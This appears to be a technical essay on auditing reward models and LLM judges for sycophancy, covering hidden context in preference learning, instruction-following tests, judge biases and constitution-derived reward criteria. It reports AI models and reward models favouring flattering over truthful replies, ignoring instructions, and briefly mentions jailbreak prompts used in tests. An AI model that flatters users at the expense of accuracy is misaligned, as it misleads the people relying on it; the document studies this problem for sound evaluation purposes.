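In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Examples include the labeller's income, mood or reading of the task. They prove that when labels depend on hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose a reply over another candidate.

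*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that training stops changing a reply's score when the reply's average predicted chance of winning matches its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance, so the scores must rank replies in the same order as their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any reply any score. The ranking also depends on which other replies the labellers saw, because these determine how often each reply wins.

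In the essay example, with only two replies to compare, the truthful reply has an average chance of winning of about 57 percent, halfway between 88 percent and 27 percent. A reward model trained on these choices learns a margin of 0.30 instead of 0.5, and the gap becomes 1.7.

The difference can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that 30 percent of users favor the truthful reply by a margin of +4, while the other 70 percent have a margin of −1. The average margin is +0.5, but the truthful reply wins only 48 percent of the comparisons, and the trained margin is −0.07. The same 48 percent would result if every user slightly preferred flattery. Halpern and colleagues point out that choice frequencies cannot distinguish such populations, even with only two replies and unlimited data.

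Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information has a high average value, because it takes these users only a moment to read and helps the minority who need it a great deal. But training follows the majority's preference, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. An instruction to assume a low-income user would produce a large gap here. The gap would come from how training combines preferences, not from labellers' mistakes.

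They also find that votes and averages rank replies in the same order when the variation in people's reactions follows the same distribution for every reply. An auditor looking for sycophancy has little reason to expect this condition to hold, because readers probably differ more over an effusive reply than over a plain one.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues on the HH-RLHF dataset shows how ordinary scores blend standards. Labellers judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, but the reward model's input does not indicate which standard applied. The experiment tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness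 data and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both.

Many developers unintentionally change the voting rule by replacing the labellers' individual votes with the majority's choice. This turns the 57 percent preference for the truthful reply into a unanimous one, and the ordinary margin can then exceed the instructed margin. According to Halpern and colleagues, the resulting rule is Copeland's, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. They also describe a proof that a reward model that scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two replies in the opposite order from every labeller.

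The formula correctly identifies two components of the gap, but an auditor should not expect to infer the labellers' intentions from the gap.

### Three readings of a gap

When a reward model favors a truthful reply by a wider margin after a request for accuracy, neither the replies nor the weights have changed, so one explanation is that the model has a bias that an instruction can correct. This explanation is most convincing when hardly any user could want the false reply. For example, few people who ask whether cracking their knuckles causes arthritis want a false answer. If a model's ordinary scores treat half of them as wanting one, those scores misrepresent what users want, and the gap between the instructed and ordinary margins measures the error.

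A model can pick up such a bias from its labellers, as in the earlier example of length. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers labellers with limited attention who prefer familiar formats or concise answers by default. This preference reverses the ranking wherever it outweighs the differences that the labellers noticed. Instructing the model to focus on the quality they neglected might undo some of this. *RewardAnything* (2025), which presents a reward model built to follow written principles, uses the same idea. On a benchmark that pits correct, concise answers against wrong but detailed ones, it instructs the model to put factual correctness above style and length.

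The gap may instead be reasonable, since a good judge should score replies differently when the user asks for something else. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of such cases. In one, an essay about pineapple on pizza is better for a nutrition class, while another essay on the topic is better for a business competition. A working reward model should show a large gap on these pairs.

Even a factual question leaves room for this reading, because a user's opinion is weak evidence about the answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier chat models the same false claims, attributed to different sources. The models also adopted claims that came from sources other than the user, and did so far more often when the source seemed credible. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. These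 results suggest that much apparent flattery is poor use of evidence, and a model instructed to ignore the user's beliefs has to discard that evidence. However, they also conclude that models give unsupported claims from users too much weight, so part of the gap would still reflect an error. They tested models that answer questions, and reward models may behave differently.

The third possibility is that the added text changed the scores for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every edit to a prompt is a "compound treatment", because it changes the wording along with whatever the researcher meant to change. They found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed a model's answer 14.9 percent of the time, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed it 14.1 percent of the time. They then reran a well-known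 discrimination test on two Llama models and found effects as large as 1.0 in log-odds, the unit used for margins, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A gap of 1.5 on a few prompts could therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

Added text can also change reward models' scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five models on utilitarian judgment. Their scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.585 with a bare template, and from 0.693 to 0.787 with an instruction that matched the task. On a test of stereotypes, an instruction changed one model's bias measure from 0.234 to −1.926, reversing its sign. The bare template contained little information about the task, so the instruction may have helped the models do it properly. But two auditors who each used a different template would have reached opposite conclusions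 about that model's bias.

An instruction can also imply things it does not mention. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a language model to play a shopper and varied only the price of a product. Raising the price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. In the same way, a request for strict accuracy may imply that the user is better educated, and a reward model might then score technical vocabulary higher whether or not it is accurate.

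Some evidence suggests that side effects mostly cancel out. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman" in front of replies to legal questions. Adding a statement to only one of the two replies changed a reward model's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while adding it to both changed accuracy by less than half a point. An instruction also applies to both replies, so its side effects may largely cancel out in the margin. However, average accuracy can stay the same while individual margins move in both directions, and a bare statement of identity gives a model less to respond to than a request does.

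The three explanations can all be partly true of the same gap. An auditor needs further tests to find out how much each contributes.

### Four assumptions and how to check them

To treat the gap as a measure of bias, an auditor has to assume that:

1. the model obeys the instruction;
2. the instruction removes the bias in question;
3. the instruction changes nothing else that affects the scores;
4. the instruction states what the model should have valued by default.

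Reversing an instruction is a good test of whether a model follows it. If a request for accuracy raises the truthful reply's margin, a request for encouragement should lower it. A model whose margin moves the same way both times is reacting to the presence of an instruction rather than its content. Pitis and colleagues found that several models kept scoring good replies above bad ones even when instructed to do the opposite, so it isn't safe to assume that a model follows instructions.

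The reversed instruction has a second use. If accuracy and encouragement are the only two intentions, and the ordinary margin is an average, the auditor can calculate the weight that the model gives to accuracy:

weight = (ordinary margin − encouragement margin) / (accuracy margin − encouragement margin)

For the unbiased model in the essay example, this is (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1), or one half. A third score therefore separates the two ingredients that the gap combines. If the ordinary margin lies outside the range of the two instructed margins, no average of the two intentions can produce it, and the auditor should suspect a side effect or an intention that neither instruction covers. However, the calculation does not expose a shared bias, since for the biased model it gives (−1 + 2.5) / (0.5 + 2.5), which is also one half.

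To find a shared bias, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, most directly from human labels made under the same instruction. In the essay example, people who see the two replies and the same request for accuracy should choose the truthful one 88 percent of the time, while the biased model predicts 62 percent even after the instruction. A hundred labelled pairs would be enough to detect this difference. However, the labellers must be able to recognize the truthful reply, and the crowd-workers in the Claude 2 study often could not on the hardest misconceptions. Known correct answers are better where they exist, and the oracle provided them in that study. Either method makes the audit less appealing because it then requires labels.

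Checking the assumption that nothing else changes requires a neutral prefix as a control, which the Claude 2 experiment lacked. If a neutral exchange raises the margin by 0.4 and the request for accuracy raises it by 1.5, the request itself probably accounts for about 1.1. The length of the prefix matters, since Yang, Levy and colleagues found that a small Llama model's answers to one medical question changed 6 percent of the time when they paraphrased 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when they paraphrased 60 percent. Because counting changed answers misses shifts too small to change an answer, they also recommend comparing probabilities instead, which for a reward model means comparing margins.

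Paraphrasing the instruction tests whether the gap depends on its wording. Ten paraphrases should give similar gaps. If the gaps range from 0.2 to 2.5, their average means little.

Neither test detects side effects that come from the instruction's meaning, because a good paraphrase has the same meaning and a neutral prefix lacks it. To detect these, an auditor can add pairs on which the instruction should make no difference or should favour agreement, such as pairs in which the user is right or cites a trustworthy source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave chat models system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The prompts made the models less willing to follow both users and reliable sources, even when the sources were right. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). A reward model with the same tendency would show a large gap on users' misconceptions,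 but the instruction would also make it penalize replies that rightly accept a correction.

### What the default should have been

No experiment can test whether the instruction states the right default. Even if a model follows a request for accuracy perfectly, with no shared bias and no side effects, the gap is an error only if the prompt called for accuracy. If half of the people who share an essay want encouragement, the unbiased model's ordinary margin of +0.5 is correct, and training it on the instructed margin of +2 would introduce an error of 1.5.

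Human labels do not help settle whether accuracy should come first. Labels made under the instruction show only which reply is more accurate, while those made without it reflect the labellers' own guesses about what users want, which are part of what the audit is examining. A survey could establish how many users want accuracy to come first. Someone would still have to choose between averaging their preferences and counting their votes, and decide whether a user's wish to be agreed with deserves any weight when the subject is, say, a drug dose. Yang, Levy and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which measures how sensitive a model is to some factor and not whether the sensitivity is appropriate.

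An auditor can make the choice of instruction less arbitrary by taking it from a standard that the developer has already published. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), for example, sets out how its models should behave, including defaults that users or developers can override. If a reward model departs from such a standard, the auditor can say that it doesn't match its developer's stated intentions. The developer can hardly object to the standard, although it may be a poor one.

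*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, uses the model's own behaviour as the baseline. It compares how far a model changes its view when the same opinion is presented as neutral evidence, as a third party's view or as the user's. Any extra change that occurs only because the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy. This method needs no correct answers and no instruction about what to value. But it assumes that a user's opinion deserves no more weight than a stranger's, which is reasonable if the question is about the capital of Australia but less reasonable if it is about the user's own symptoms.

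There is a good argument for making accuracy the default for factual claims. People who want comfort can ask for it, but people with a false belief don't know that they need correcting. False reassurance can also do more harm, since it can lead someone to act on a mistake, while a gentle correction disappoints someone who hoped for agreement. This argument supports accuracy delivered with tact, whereas the Claude 2 request about mistaken beliefs covered only accuracy. An instruction that names a single value tends to produce a larger margin than a sensible default would, which exaggerates the gap. An auditor would do better to write out the whole default, including how much kindness and brevity should count.

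The argument is much weaker when users ask for feedback on a beginner's poem or a eulogy. Users know whether they want criticism of their own writing, and many reasonably don't. On such prompts, the gap between ordinary scores and scores under an instruction to be strictly honest mostly measures the difference between two legitimate requests. An auditor should not combine it with the gaps on factual questions into a single figure for sycophancy.

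## Tests of whether reward models follow instructions

An instructed baseline is only useful if the reward model follows the instruction. Testing this requires pairs of replies whose ranking should change with the instruction. Pitis and colleagues found no open dataset of such pairs when they began their work. In the closest one, Preference Bench, the reply that best meets the stated criterion is usually the better reply even without that criterion. The reward model UltraRM agreed with the benchmark's labels 88.8 percent of the time without the criterion and 91.0 percent with it, so a model could do well on the benchmark without using the instructions.

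### Pairs that reverse with the criterion

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues released datasets of "reasonable preference reversals", with more than 20,000 combinations of a prompt, a context and a preference. The combinations come in pairs that share a prompt and two replies but have different contexts, which reverse which reply is better. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data.

In the pair about pineapple on pizza, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why it belongs there. One criterion calls for verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other for the economic impact on the food industry. The first essay mentions vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second discusses sales, market reach and supply chains. The user's prompt favours neither essay, so a model that ignores the criterion has no basis for choosing between them.

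A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a nutrition class or a business competition, from which the model has to work out what the user needs. In blind checks of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with 97 percent of the labels in the criterion version and 95 percent in the scenario version.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
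| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral CARM (7B), fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models, which their developers did not train to apply a separate criterion. They still respond well to one, which is encouraging for the instructed baseline because it depends on this ability. Both models do worse when they have to infer the criterion from a scenario, and so does GPT-4 Turbo.

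The last row shows a "context-aware reward model" that Pitis and colleagues made by training Mistral RM further on about 34,000 samples from the reversal datasets and a general preference dataset. Its score of 98.5 percent overstates how well it follows instructions in general, because the test items came from the same process as much of the training data. On Multifaceted Bench, which another team built from varied system prompts, the extra training raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. The skill therefore carries over only partly to unfamiliar instructions. On the general benchmark RewardBench, accuracy without any context rose from 81.8 to 83.8 percent, so the extra training did not weaken ordinary scoring.

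### Asking for bad answers

Both pineapple essays are reasonable, so the criterion only has to break a tie. An instruction against flattery is harder to follow if the reward model strongly favours flattery. Pitis and colleagues tested this kind of conflict with 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' replies. They told the models that they wanted examples of how an assistant should not respond, and that poor responses should get higher ratings.

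UltraRM agreed with the human choices 77.1 percent of the time without this instruction and 71.9 percent with it. Reversing every ranking would have lowered agreement to 22.9 percent, so UltraRM moved only about a tenth of the way to a full reversal. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0 to 39.3 percent, about three quarters of the way, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 77.2 to 51.8 percent, a little under half of the way.

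UltraRM's result depended heavily on the replies. On Preference Bench, the same instruction cut its agreement from 88.8 to 46.7 percent, more than halfway to a full reversal. A single figure for how well a model follows even one instruction can therefore be misleading.

Pitis and colleagues also tested a prompt announcing a "game of nonsense", in which replies should make no sense and ratings should be random. Random ratings should agree with the human choices about 50 percent of the time. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement was 49.8 percent, while UltraRM's stayed at 71.8 percent. This test is harder to interpret because the prompt contains two instructions. A model that followed the first by favouring the more nonsensical reply would fall below 50 percent, which may explain the 28.9 percent for the base version of Llama 3 70B.

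These results show that a reward model can follow a criterion when its usual preferences don't favor either answer, but mostly disregard one that goes against those preferences. An audit for bias needs the model to follow criteria that go against its preferences. However, no auditor would use either instruction in practice, and a model that fails to reward bad answers might still follow a request for accuracy.

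### How a disobedient model passes an audit

Suppose that an instruction moves the margin only a fraction λ of the way from its ordinary value to the value it would have if the model complied fully. The instruction gap is then

G = λ × (margin under full compliance − ordinary margin)

Suppose a reward model gives a truthful reply a margin of −1 against a flattering one, and full compliance with a request for accuracy would make the margin +2. If λ is 1, the gap is 3 and the ranking reverses, so the auditor notices the problem. If λ is 0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the instructed margin is −0.7, so the flattering reply wins with or without the request. The bias is the same in both cases, but an auditor who takes a small gap as a sign of a small bias would pass the model in the second case, where the gap is small only because the model mostly ignored the request.

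In the Claude 2 experiment, the instructed preference model did much worse than the oracle. The instruction may have had little effect on its scores, or the model may have applied the instruction but been unable to recognize the truthful replies. Sharma and colleagues did not separately test whether the model followed instructions, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations.

UltraRM's compliance with instructions varied so much between two sets of replies that dividing the gap by a value of λ from another test would not be a safe correction. An auditor has to measure compliance on replies like the ones being audited.

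### Picking out what matters from a long profile

Instructions can also fail because they contain too much information. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use a long description of a user to choose between two replies. They built 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about subjects such as religion, family and politics. They combined these with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 simulated users.

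GPT-4o then wrote two replies with opposing stances to each of 24 prompts, such as a question about whether family is important. It reworked the replies to be long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Crossing the users with the replies produced 165,888 pairs. Ghate and colleagues ran four LLM judges and two trained reward models on these pairs under eleven prompting conditions.

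With no information about the user, the best model chose the right reply 42 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from a balanced dataset. Its accuracy rose to about 75 percent with the full profile and to above 99 percent with only the facts relevant to the question.

That last figure is high partly because the team kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly when it saw only the relevant facts, which is the same condition the figure measures. But the filter also rules out ambiguous replies as the main reason for the 25-point loss. The full profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style, and the models often failed to find or apply the few that mattered.

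This is a problem for auditors because a model may follow a complete statement of the right default less reliably than an instruction only to be accurate. With a long standard such as OpenAI's Model Spec, someone would probably have to choose which relevant passages to give the model for each prompt.

Letting a judge reason in writing before it answers can help. GPT-4.1-Mini gained 5 to 6 percentage points from this when the user's profile included values. In one case, the profile described a user who did not consider God important in their life but endorsed traditional norms for children. The model chose a reply that affirmed faith when it answered at once, but one that acknowledged secular alternatives when it reasoned first. Llama 3.1 8B did not benefit, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested with its built-in reasoning switched off.

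#### Default leanings

When given no profile, all six models leaned towards secular replies, such as ones that gave God little importance, and moderately favoured self-expression over economic and physical security. Most also preferred long, formal and difficult text. GPT-4.1-Mini showed the clearest preference for confident language, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise replies.

Ghate and colleagues then gave the models pairs in which one reply matched the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other matched the style but not the values. The user's profile did not state which should take priority. The models favoured the reply with the matching style by an average of 32.8 percentage points, and one trained reward model, Skywork-Qwen, favoured it by 46.6 points. The models still favoured style when the team reduced the profile to four statements of each kind, so the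 number of value statements does not explain the result.

Accuracy improved when the prompt stated the right order of priority. An instruction to "prioritize truth" has this advantage because it ranks truth above other qualities. An instruction that asked only for accuracy and warmth would not rank them, and these results suggest that the model might often favor warmth when the two conflict.

### Stated criteria in newer models

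*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast between stated and implied preferences. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what a particular user wanted from an answer. Each question has two replies, one that satisfies the list and one that avoids it but is still accurate and relevant. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, chose the reply that satisfied the list in 72 to 76 percent of cases without any information about the user, and in 98 to 99 percent when given the exact list.

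Giving the reward models a user's past questions instead of the list made them less accurate than giving them no information. Accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. Applying a criterion is therefore easier for these models than inferring one, as it was for the models that Ghate and colleagues tested.

The result with the exact list should be discounted somewhat, though, because Gemini 3 Flash had also written the replies, following instructions to meet or avoid the same criteria. The two kinds of reply were also easy to tell apart, since human annotators rated them about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the criteria.

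Trained reward models did much worse on a benchmark with subtler cues. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 1,097 sets of four replies, which differed in traits such as formality, length and technical detail. For each reply, they rewrote the user's request to make that reply the right one. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal reply, while a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a casual one. The best model, the trained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked the right reply above a wrong one in 70.0 percent of comparisons. No model picked the right reply out of four more than 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

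These figures are lower than UltraRM's 87.6 percent on the older reversal pairs, but they do not mean that reward models have become worse at following instructions. The requests in the newer benchmark imply a style without naming it as a criterion, so they are more like the scenarios, on which UltraRM scored 77.3 percent.

Zhou and Li also paraphrased each request twice and checked whether the model ranked all four replies in the same order every time. The Skywork model did so in 58.0 percent of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that they prompted to write out a ranking, did so in only 16.3 percent, although it was about equally accurate. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst replies counts as a failure, but the result suggests that an instructed baseline could change noticeably with the wording of the request.

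### Reversing the criterion or the examples

Reversing an instruction tests whether a model follows it more directly than a rise in accuracy does. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) applied this test to HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They kept each reply the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so that a pass should become a fail and vice versa. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of cases for replies by one model and 32.2 percent for replies by another.

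Failure to follow instructions does not fully explain this poor result. The judge is a small model from 2024, and it also did poorly when the criterion stayed fixed and the reply changed from satisfying it to violating it, reversing its verdict in only 37.7 percent of cases. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may have been faulty. A reply can also fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a reply that never mentions a dose gives neither the correct dose nor a wrong one.

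Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. This may be because some criteria are harder to meet, but the wording may also push the judge towards a pass or a fail regardless of the reply. In an instructed baseline, this effect would cancel out if it were equal for both replies.

Reward models can also be given examples instead of written instructions, and the same check applies. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that predict a user's next choice from several past choices, with the chosen and rejected replies marked. For a Qwen model, adding these examples raised accuracy on one dataset's training data from 48 to 97 percent. But when the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the examples described a user with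 the opposite taste, the models still made the same prediction in 86 percent of the cases they had originally predicted correctly.

The models clearly used the examples but made little use of the preferences in them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. An auditor who saw only the rise in accuracy would have concluded that the models had learned what each user liked.

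### Instructions that contradict a judge's beliefs

The results so far mostly concern matters of taste. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges follow instructions on questions of fact. They told thirteen judges to grade answers only by whether they matched a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. If the true answer to a question about a goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon but the reference names Jens Lehmann, a judge that follows the instruction must mark "Lehmann" as correct.

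The researchers tried plausible substitutes like this one and random ones of the same type, such as a person who never played football. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the original references and with random substitutes. Half the answers match the reference, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Judge | Original reference | Random substitute |
|---|---|---|
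| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o and the plain Qwen model mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the substituted reference. They could follow the procedure, since the drop in performance almost disappeared when the substituted reference agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief. Larger models were not consistently better, and some did worse than smaller ones. The problem was greatest for stable facts and well-known people, about which a judge is likely to have firm beliefs.

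A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Built-in reasoning reduced the Qwen model's drop. GPT-5 scored at least 95 percent on all four sets of questions, so this failure is not inherent in LLM judges.

The older failures therefore persist in some models much more than in others. Strong judges now apply a short, explicit criterion almost perfectly when the replies clearly differ on it, even if it contradicts what they learned in training. Small judges still often fail to do so, and trained reward models remain sensitive to wording and weak at inferring a preference from a request. None of these later studies repeated the test of instructing trained reward models to reward bad answers, so it is unclear whether current ones would still resist. The newest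 models in these studies date from early 2026, and judges built on the latest frontier models may do better.

### From obedience to truth

A reward model could pass every one of these tests and still give a poor baseline for truthfulness. Pitis and colleagues made their pairs easy to judge once the criterion was known, so that people would agree on the labels. A careful reader can see whether an essay mentions vitamin C or whether a definition is formal, but needs outside knowledge to tell whether a well-written paragraph is right about whether the sun looks yellow from space. If the reward model lacks that knowledge too, it can weight accuracy as heavily as instructed and still score a false paragraph above a true one.

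Lee and colleagues found that their judges tended to fall back on their own beliefs. This counts as disobedience when the instruction is to follow a reference, but as compliance when it is to prioritize truth, since a model has little else to judge truth by. Scores under the truth instruction therefore reflect what the model believes. Common misconceptions are repeated often enough that a model may firmly believe some of them, and on those the instruction could even increase the margin in favour of the false reply.

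Pitis and colleagues tested instructions on about 220 human comparisons of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding a context suited to each category raised UltraRM's accuracy from 86.4 to 89.1 percent and GPT-4 Turbo's from 87.1 to 87.3 percent. These gains are far smaller than those on the reversal pairs. The models may already have been applying roughly the right standard, or perhaps no instruction could have fixed the remaining errors.

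Human labels for separate criteria would make such results easier to interpret. For *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge replies to prompts with images, people chose the better reply under each of several criteria. Different criteria can favour different replies. A similar dataset for reward models could include pairs in which the more accurate reply is less pleasant, labelled by people who had time to check the facts.

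An auditor can also test whether a reward model failed to apply an instruction or lacked the relevant knowledge. One way is to compare its scores for two plain statements of the same length and tone, one true and one false, such as "the sun looks white from space" and "the sun looks yellow from space". If the true statement scores higher, but the model still scores a flattering falsehood above a correction after a request for accuracy, it has probably failed to apply the instruction. If the false statement scores higher, a better-worded instruction is unlikely to help, and the auditor needs an outside source for the answer.

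## Biases and choices that an explicit instruction does not settle

A reward model or LLM judge can follow an instruction when scoring most replies and still favour something the instruction discourages. Its scores also depend on choices the instruction leaves open, such as how much tact to give up for accuracy. In both cases, the scores contain preferences that nobody wrote down, and an auditor who uses the scores as a baseline adopts those preferences.

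### Rankings made under a constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a discouraged preference of this kind. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 scored criteria, such as overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. They used only 89 of these because many of the criteria rarely distinguished the replies in their experiments.

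Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a collection of replies on these criteria. Each model also ranked the replies to every prompt with the full constitution in view. It picked the reply that best fitted the constitution, then the best of those left, and so on. Gaebler and colleagues then looked for the weights with which the scores best predict the rankings:

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + β₂φ₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y)

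Each φ is a reply's score on one criterion, and each β is the weight of that criterion. They fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. At each step, a reply with reward r is picked next with probability e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the replies still available. If three replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67 percent chance of being picked first, and the second then has a 73 percent chance of beating the third, so the predicted chance of the whole ranking is 49 percent. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings, about 800 per model, as probable as possible.

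Sycophancy is hard to score from the reply alone, because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore rewrites the conversation without the user's opinion, gets a fresh reply from the same model, and compares the substance of the two replies. Suppose a user says they like a poem, and the original reply rates it 4 out of 5 while the fresh reply rates it 3. The grader counts this shift towards what the user wanted to hear as sycophancy, which it scores from 0 to 4. A shift in the opposite direction counts under a separate criterion, "performative independence".

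The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have a negative weight. Its weight was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. A positive weight means that when two replies have the same scores on the other 88 criteria, the more sycophantic one is more likely to win. With an invented weight of 0.3 and a two-point difference in sycophancy, it would win 65 percent of the time. Gemma made these choices with the constitution in its prompt, so the instruction did not remove the preference, and an instruction gap would not include it. Qwen's result also falls short of the constitution, because a weight near zero means it was roughly indifferent to sycophancy.

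Other evidence suggests that models can still favor what most people prefer when given an explicit criterion. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that judges from the Qwen3 family were consistently less accurate when the stated criterion went against the majority preference. The paper attributes this to training that had taught the models what most people prefer.

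Gemma's positive weight may also come from grading error. Gemma scored the replies as well as ranking them, and each sycophancy score depends on a single fresh reply. If that fresh reply is unusually harsh, an honest reply looks flattering by comparison. Random errors usually pull a weight towards zero, so they are more likely to hide a preference for sycophancy than to create a false one, but consistent errors could do either.

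Gemma's positive sycophancy weight could also arise because replies that bend towards the user are warmer or more attentive in ways that the other criteria miss. The weight would then include the value of that warmth. A general preference for generous ratings is a less likely explanation, because each text appears once with a user who likes it and once with a user who dislikes it, so the effects of generosity should largely cancel out. Some weights may also be imprecise, since the experiment estimates 89 of them from about 800 rankings. The positive weight is a good reason to suspect that some bias remains in Gemma, but not proof. The experiment also cannot show how much the constitution had already reduced the bias, because the models ranked replies only under the constitution.

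### Changing the weight directly

Gaebler and colleagues next lowered the reward of any reply whose judgment had shifted toward or away from the user's opinion. They selected the reply with the highest adjusted reward for each training prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate these replies. They measured the effect with the feedback task from the Claude 2 study, but required a rating from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings of the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it.

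Larger penalties brought the two ratings closer together in all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect also appeared with arguments. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because a sycophantic reply can win if the grader wrongly gives it a low sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would reduce this error.

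These results suggest that the sycophancy score measures something real, because selecting against it changed how the trained models rated new texts. They also suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy by adjusting the reward directly. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy despite a long document discouraging it, but changing one number in the reward reduced it. Developers can also require in advance that the weights on undesirable behaviour be zero or negative. Gaebler and colleagues obtained similar results with this restriction.

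A related experiment tested whether explicit criteria can keep out a bias in the preference labels. The models recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people with female or male names. Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Assistants trained with ordinary neural reward models increasingly made stereotypical recommendations, even about films, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The criteria can measure whether a model treats women and men differently but not which group benefits, so the reward cannot directly favour the stereotype. The comparison somewhat favours the criteria, because the neural models learned from 400 altered pairs while the weighted criteria were fitted to 200, along with unaltered rankings from other tasks.

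### When the criteria conflict

Gemma's rankings went against a principle in the constitution. More often, a judge must choose between two principles without being told how to weigh them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Reply A says that walking is free and that the bus is faster for longer trips. Reply B briefly recommends one option. The instruction lists four criteria but no weights, so the two weightings below are equally consistent with it.

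| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Reply A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and reply B wins by the same margin under the second. A judge that picks either reply has added a premise of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" if the judge does not state the premise. They use the term to describe the verdict and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

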